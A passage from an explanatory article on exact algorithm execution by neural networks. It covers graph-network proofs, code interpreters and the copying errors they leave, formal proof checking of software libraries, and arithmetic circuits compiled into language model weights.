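The proof requires infinite width and training data already divided into steps. It also requires an encoding that keeps the rules from interfering with each other, which ordinary training data rarely have. The input size is fixed, so handling longer numbers means training new networks. The researchers tested the theory only on their simplest task, rearranging bits, using actual networks with 50,000 hidden units.

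Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues extended the method to graphs in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026). Every node uses the same group of trained networks, so the graph can vary in size. The proof covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman–Ford and message flooding, which spreads a message to every node. It also covers any other algorithm in which nodes work in rounds and communicate only with their neighbours, provided that each node has limited memory and a limited number of links. For algorithms that need a unique number for each node, the graph also has a maximum size, which is 1,023 nodes with ten-bit numbers.

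The theory can require thousands of networks even when messages have fewer than ten bits and nodes have fewer than ten links. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues had the resources to test only one algorithm, message flooding. As they added networks, accuracy on all possible trees with seven nodes reached 100 percent with far fewer networks than the theory requires. These proofs show that ordinary training methods can produce networks that execute these algorithms exactly, but they don't yet offer a practical way to build one.

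### Is the network only a lookup table?

A table of Sketchpad's 2,446 views and their correct outputs, together with the runtime, is already a complete arithmetic program. Replacing the model with this table would give the same answers much faster, since the model takes about a tenth of a second per step on a laptop. The adapter's training data included every view, so the model never had to handle one it hadn't been trained on.

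An experiment with untrained networks strengthens this objection. Lewandowski and colleagues left a network's weights at their random starting values and trained only a codebook, which translates symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. Large enough networks of several types then applied all 1,857 rules correctly. The researchers conclude that networks can run any program even before training. But they trained the codebook to produce the right outputs, so it may contain much of the information about the rules. Either way, applying every rule in a finite table correctly is very weak evidence that a network learned to compute from its training on text.

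The objection is right about where the algorithm comes from, but the guarantee still holds. A Turing machine's rules are also a finite table, and people who do long addition by hand rely on memorised sums of single digits. Exact execution requires every step to be correct, but the network doesn't have to discover the steps. The network's control over the procedure varies. In multiplication, Sketchpad's model chooses each next operation, while in division the runtime controls the main loop.

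Some of the other networks generalised beyond their training examples. The one that Cai and colleagues certified was trained on only 200 demonstrations, which didn't include every situation in the 20,181 sums. The networks in Back de Luca and colleagues' proof are trained on every local rule but must combine the rules correctly on inputs that weren't in the training data.

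## Handing the execution to code

Sketchpad leaves the layout and bookkeeping to ordinary code. Most commercial systems go further and let a code execution tool do the whole calculation.

### A 60-digit sum, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the sum of two 60-digit numbers. Getting the answer through a tool takes five steps:

1. The model has to recognise that the sum calls for the tool and not answer directly.
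2. It writes a program.
3. It copies both numbers into the program.
4. The software around the model pauses it, sends the program to an interpreter in an isolated environment, and adds the output to the model's text.
5. The model resumes and copies the output into its answer.

The program can be very short:

```
a = 482915067338204771596018243657890124365708911246530877402169
b = 317084932661795228403981756342109875634291088753469122597831
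print(a + b)
```

This sum is hard to do column by column because the units sum to 10 and each of the next 58 columns sums to 9, so a single carry travels all the way to the first digit. The answer is an 8 followed by 59 zeros. Python gets it right because its integers can be any length that fits in memory.

Only the fourth step is exact. The network does the other steps, including copying 120 digits into the program and 60 out of it. If it copied each digit correctly 99.99 percent of the time, independently, all 180 would be right in about 98 percent of cases. Long runs of one symbol may be especially risky. For example, o4-mini left a checker out of a long block.

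The tool makes a 60-column addition easier, because copying a digit is easier than working out a carry, but it doesn't make the task shorter. It saves much more work in multiplication, where two 30-digit numbers need 900 single-digit products but at most 120 digits of copying. The saving is larger still for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the model copies one small number into the program and the program prints 32,767 moves. Developers can avoid the copying altogether by having the program read its data from a file and the software show the output directly to the user.

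Handing execution to code dates from the early 2020s. Program-aided language models (PAL), from 2023, write their reasoning as a program that Python then runs. Toolformer, from the same year, taught a model to call tools such as a calculator. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) describes how Toolformer gets training data without human labels. The model inserts calls into existing text wherever it predicts they will help, and the developers keep a call only if its result makes the text easier to predict.

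### Calls that don't happen

In the addition study, the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro still made with code execution were skipped calls, which belong to the first of the five steps, and miscopied results, which belong to the last. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, which may have led the model to skip some calls.

Small changes in instructions can determine whether a model uses a tool at all. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" on arithmetic, with a calculator available. The student, from the Gemma-3 family, never called the calculator when the system prompt was one written for another family, Qwen3. With a modified prompt, it called the calculator in 12.2 percent of its replies before training, while its teacher did so in 1.4 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will use a tool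 just because it has one. These rates don't show which calls were needed, since a model can do an easy sum correctly without help.

Skipping a necessary tool call is worse than making a needless one, which usually only adds delay. The user sees a number either way and may not know whether the model or the tool produced it. Where exactness matters, the surrounding software can require a call or reject an answer that doesn't match the tool's output.

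### Writing the program and running it

When a model uses a tool, it expresses its solution as code instead of prose, and a computer carries it out. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two changes by comparing three procedures. In the first, the model reasons in words. In the second, it writes a Python program and works through it without running it. In the third, Python runs that same program.

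The 40 tasks included arithmetic, graph algorithms, string matching and difficult optimisation problems, some of them from CLRS-30. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, each attempted 1,113 problems three times. Two stronger models attempted a subset of 350 problems.

| Procedure | Six models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.2% | 149 of 350 | 174 of 330 |
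| Writing a program and working through it | 17.4% | 145 of 350 | 116 of 158 |
| Running the same program in Python | 48.8% | 175 of 324 | 107 of 138 |

For the six models, writing code made almost no difference until a computer ran it. Tong and colleagues break the gain down with a simple formula. Let *c* be the probability that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let *e* be the probability that the model gets a wrong answer from a program that works, and *r* the probability that it gets the right answer despite a program that fails. Then:

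gain from running the program = *c* × *e* − (1 − *c*) × *r*

The first term was 33.1 percentage points and the second was 1.6. Since *c* was 48.8 percent, this means *e* was about 68 percent and *r* about 3 percent. Even when the models wrote a correct program, they worked out the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence that execution can fail when the plan is right.

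The size of the gain depends on the tasks. On six hard optimisation tasks, running the program raised accuracy from 17 to 70 percent. But the programs could use PuLP, a library for setting up and solving such problems, so a model could leave both the choice of algorithm and its execution to the library. On five other tasks, including sorting, all three procedures scored zero. A few lines of Python can sort a list, so a mismatch in the expected answer format is a more likely cause than a failure to execute.

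The results for stronger models are less certain. GPT-5.4 gained about 13 points from running the program. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have gained 4, but fewer than half of its programs and simulations were counted, apparently because the software couldn't read the rest. If every missing reply counted as wrong, Claude would have done best when it reasoned in words, with 174 right answers against 107. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the best current models need an interpreter for problems of this size.

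An interpreter also doesn't check whether a program does what the user wanted. Of the programs that failed, 70 percent finished normally but returned a wrong answer, 9 percent had syntax errors, 12 percent crashed and 9 percent ran out of time. Crashes and syntax errors are easy to notice, so the model can try again, but a program that finishes normally gives no sign that its answer is wrong.

### An unreliable writer and an exact checker

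A proof checker can catch that kind of mistake, provided someone has stated precisely what the program should do. The model writes the program and a formal proof that it meets this specification, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step of the proof by fixed rules.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because invented steps do no harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the model needs 1/*q* attempts on average, or 100 at a success rate of 1 percent. A low success rate slows the search but doesn't let a false result through. Voting gives weaker protection because it accepts any wrong answer that the model repeats often enough, whereas the checker rejects an invalid proof however often the model repeats it.

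Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, used this division of labour on 123 open-source libraries in October 2026. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian, describes the process. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points (places where other software calls a library) would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, and Rocq checked them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

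One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzz tests had missed bugs like this for years because random inputs rarely trigger them, just as random sums rarely test a long carry. The guarantee covers only the properties and inputs named in each proof, so a library proven not to crash can still compute wrong results. It also applies only to single-threaded RISC-V programs in a simulated Linux environment.

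Choosing the right property can be the hardest part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. A logic bug occurs when software breaks a rule it should follow. The model found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code. No proof assistant checked the proofs, but the scoring was exact because the model had to produce an input on which the faulty and repaired programs behaved differently.

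Keeping track of state becomes a problem again in long proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude agents working on a machine-checked proof made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The checker could verify each finished piece but couldn't organise the work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records the theorem statements and their dependencies. They used these records to decide what to prove next.

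### Putting the calculator inside the model

Calling an outside tool interrupts the model, so several groups have tried to build exact computation into the network. Bie and colleagues mention OccamLLM, a 2024 system that adds a symbolic component to a language model to do exact arithmetic in a single step.

Dietz and Klakow's Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC) sits after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained part reads the two numbers and the operation from the model's activations. A fixed routine does the arithmetic on the graphics processor, and another trained part feeds the result into the tokens that follow. The original model's weights don't change. Training normally traces an error back through every calculation that contributed to it, but the fixed routine blocks this, so Dietz and Klakow train the reading part directly to produce the correct numbers and operation.

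The system reached 98 to 99 percent accuracy on a benchmark of arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits, including multiplication. The calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the remaining errors must arise mostly when the trained parts read the problem or write the answer. The model has learned to use a calculator, and its errors are similar to those of a model that uses Python but miscopies numbers into the code or from its output.

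*How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly* (Posch, 2026) describes a similar but less successful attempt, Alvaro Videla's Rune project, which monitors a model's internal state for a calculation and inserts the correct result. It partly worked, but Posch reports that it ultimately failed.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds an arithmetic circuit to an existing language model without any training. A compiler calculates the circuit's weights and adds them alongside the values the model already uses. The circuit handles addition and subtraction of six-digit numbers, and multiplication when the two numbers have at most seven digits between them. On 1,200 problems, Qwen 3.5 4B with the circuit made no errors and Granite 4.2 3B made ten. With ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead, the models got 62 and 42 percent right, respectively.

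Granite's errors disappeared when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic instead of bfloat16. Sah proved that 32-bit rounding can't change a carry for values up to 81, the largest product of two digits. In bfloat16, the proof covers values only up to 28, so Qwen's perfect test score in that format doesn't guarantee that its circuit is always correct.

### Running whole programs in the weights

Percepta's transformer contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that programmers can compile languages such as C into. The model reads the program as tokens and writes a record of every instruction it carries out. To add 3 and 5, it records putting each number on a stack, replacing them with 8, and printing the result.

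The model can't overwrite its text, so it needs a way to find the latest value stored at a given memory address. Attention can do this with only two numbers per stored item. Store address *j* as the pair (2*j*, −*j*²) and look up address *i* with the pair (*i*, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the score:

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

The score is highest when *j* = *i*. For address 4, the stored addresses 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. Pairs like these are points on a plane, and a geometric search can find the highest-scoring one without comparing them all. Tzamos reports that the time per look-up therefore grows with the logarithm of the run's length, and that the model generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The model solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional solver.

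According to Tzamos, if the solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. That holds only if the hardware stores numbers precisely enough. The right address always scores 1 higher than its neighbours, but the scores grow with *i*². Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, or 4,096², so with this formula, look-ups at much higher addresses need greater precision.

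The record also grows for as long as the program runs. *Loom* (2026) avoids this by keeping the program and its data in a state of fixed size.

Percepta's post says at one point that the model "learns" its interpreter, but it also says that the team generated the weights with a compiler.

Other projects have put processors into ordinary chat models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, which adds a 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers, and its successor, QwenPU. Running a program this way can be extremely slow. When QwenPU runs a tiny story-writing model as a C program, the host model processes about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

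Chawla and Dhiman instead trained a small story generator whose arithmetic uses only whole numbers small enough to be exact in bfloat16. They then compiled it directly into a host model, which needs one token per character. Here, training did produce the inner procedure, and the compiled copy reproduced it exactly in the tested runs. But the generator predicts text less well than the one QwenPU runs. The host must still decide when to use the generator by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the user wants a story, so moving a tool into the weights doesn't remove the risk that the model fails to call it.

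### Does a model with an interpreter execute the algorithm?

One view is that a neural network that hands the execution to code still counts as executing the algorithm, because we should judge the whole system. Few people could add two 60-digit numbers in their heads, but someone who does it with pencil and paper has still carried out long addition. By this reasoning, taking away a model's interpreter is as artificial as taking away a person's paper.

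Tzamos takes the opposite view, arguing that when a model sends its program to an interpreter, the model specifies the computation but the interpreter performs it. Tzamos compares this to people being unable to fly even though they have built aeroplanes that fly for them.

An interpreter is more like a pocket calculator than pencil and paper, because it does the adding itself. Paper stores the digits and the carries, but the person still adds every column, so it is more like a model's written steps or the digital sheet in Sketchpad. A person who knows long addition can still add on paper without a calculator, but the six models that Tong and colleagues tested usually couldn't carry out the steps without an interpreter, even with a correct program to follow.

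The choice depends, as in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, on whether the aim is to get a right answer or to measure the network itself. Even someone who only needs right answers should test the calling and copying as well as the arithmetic. Compiled weights don't fully fit either view. Percepta's transformer computes every step in its own layers, so the aeroplane objection doesn't apply to it, but engineers put the procedure there, much as they would install software on a computer.
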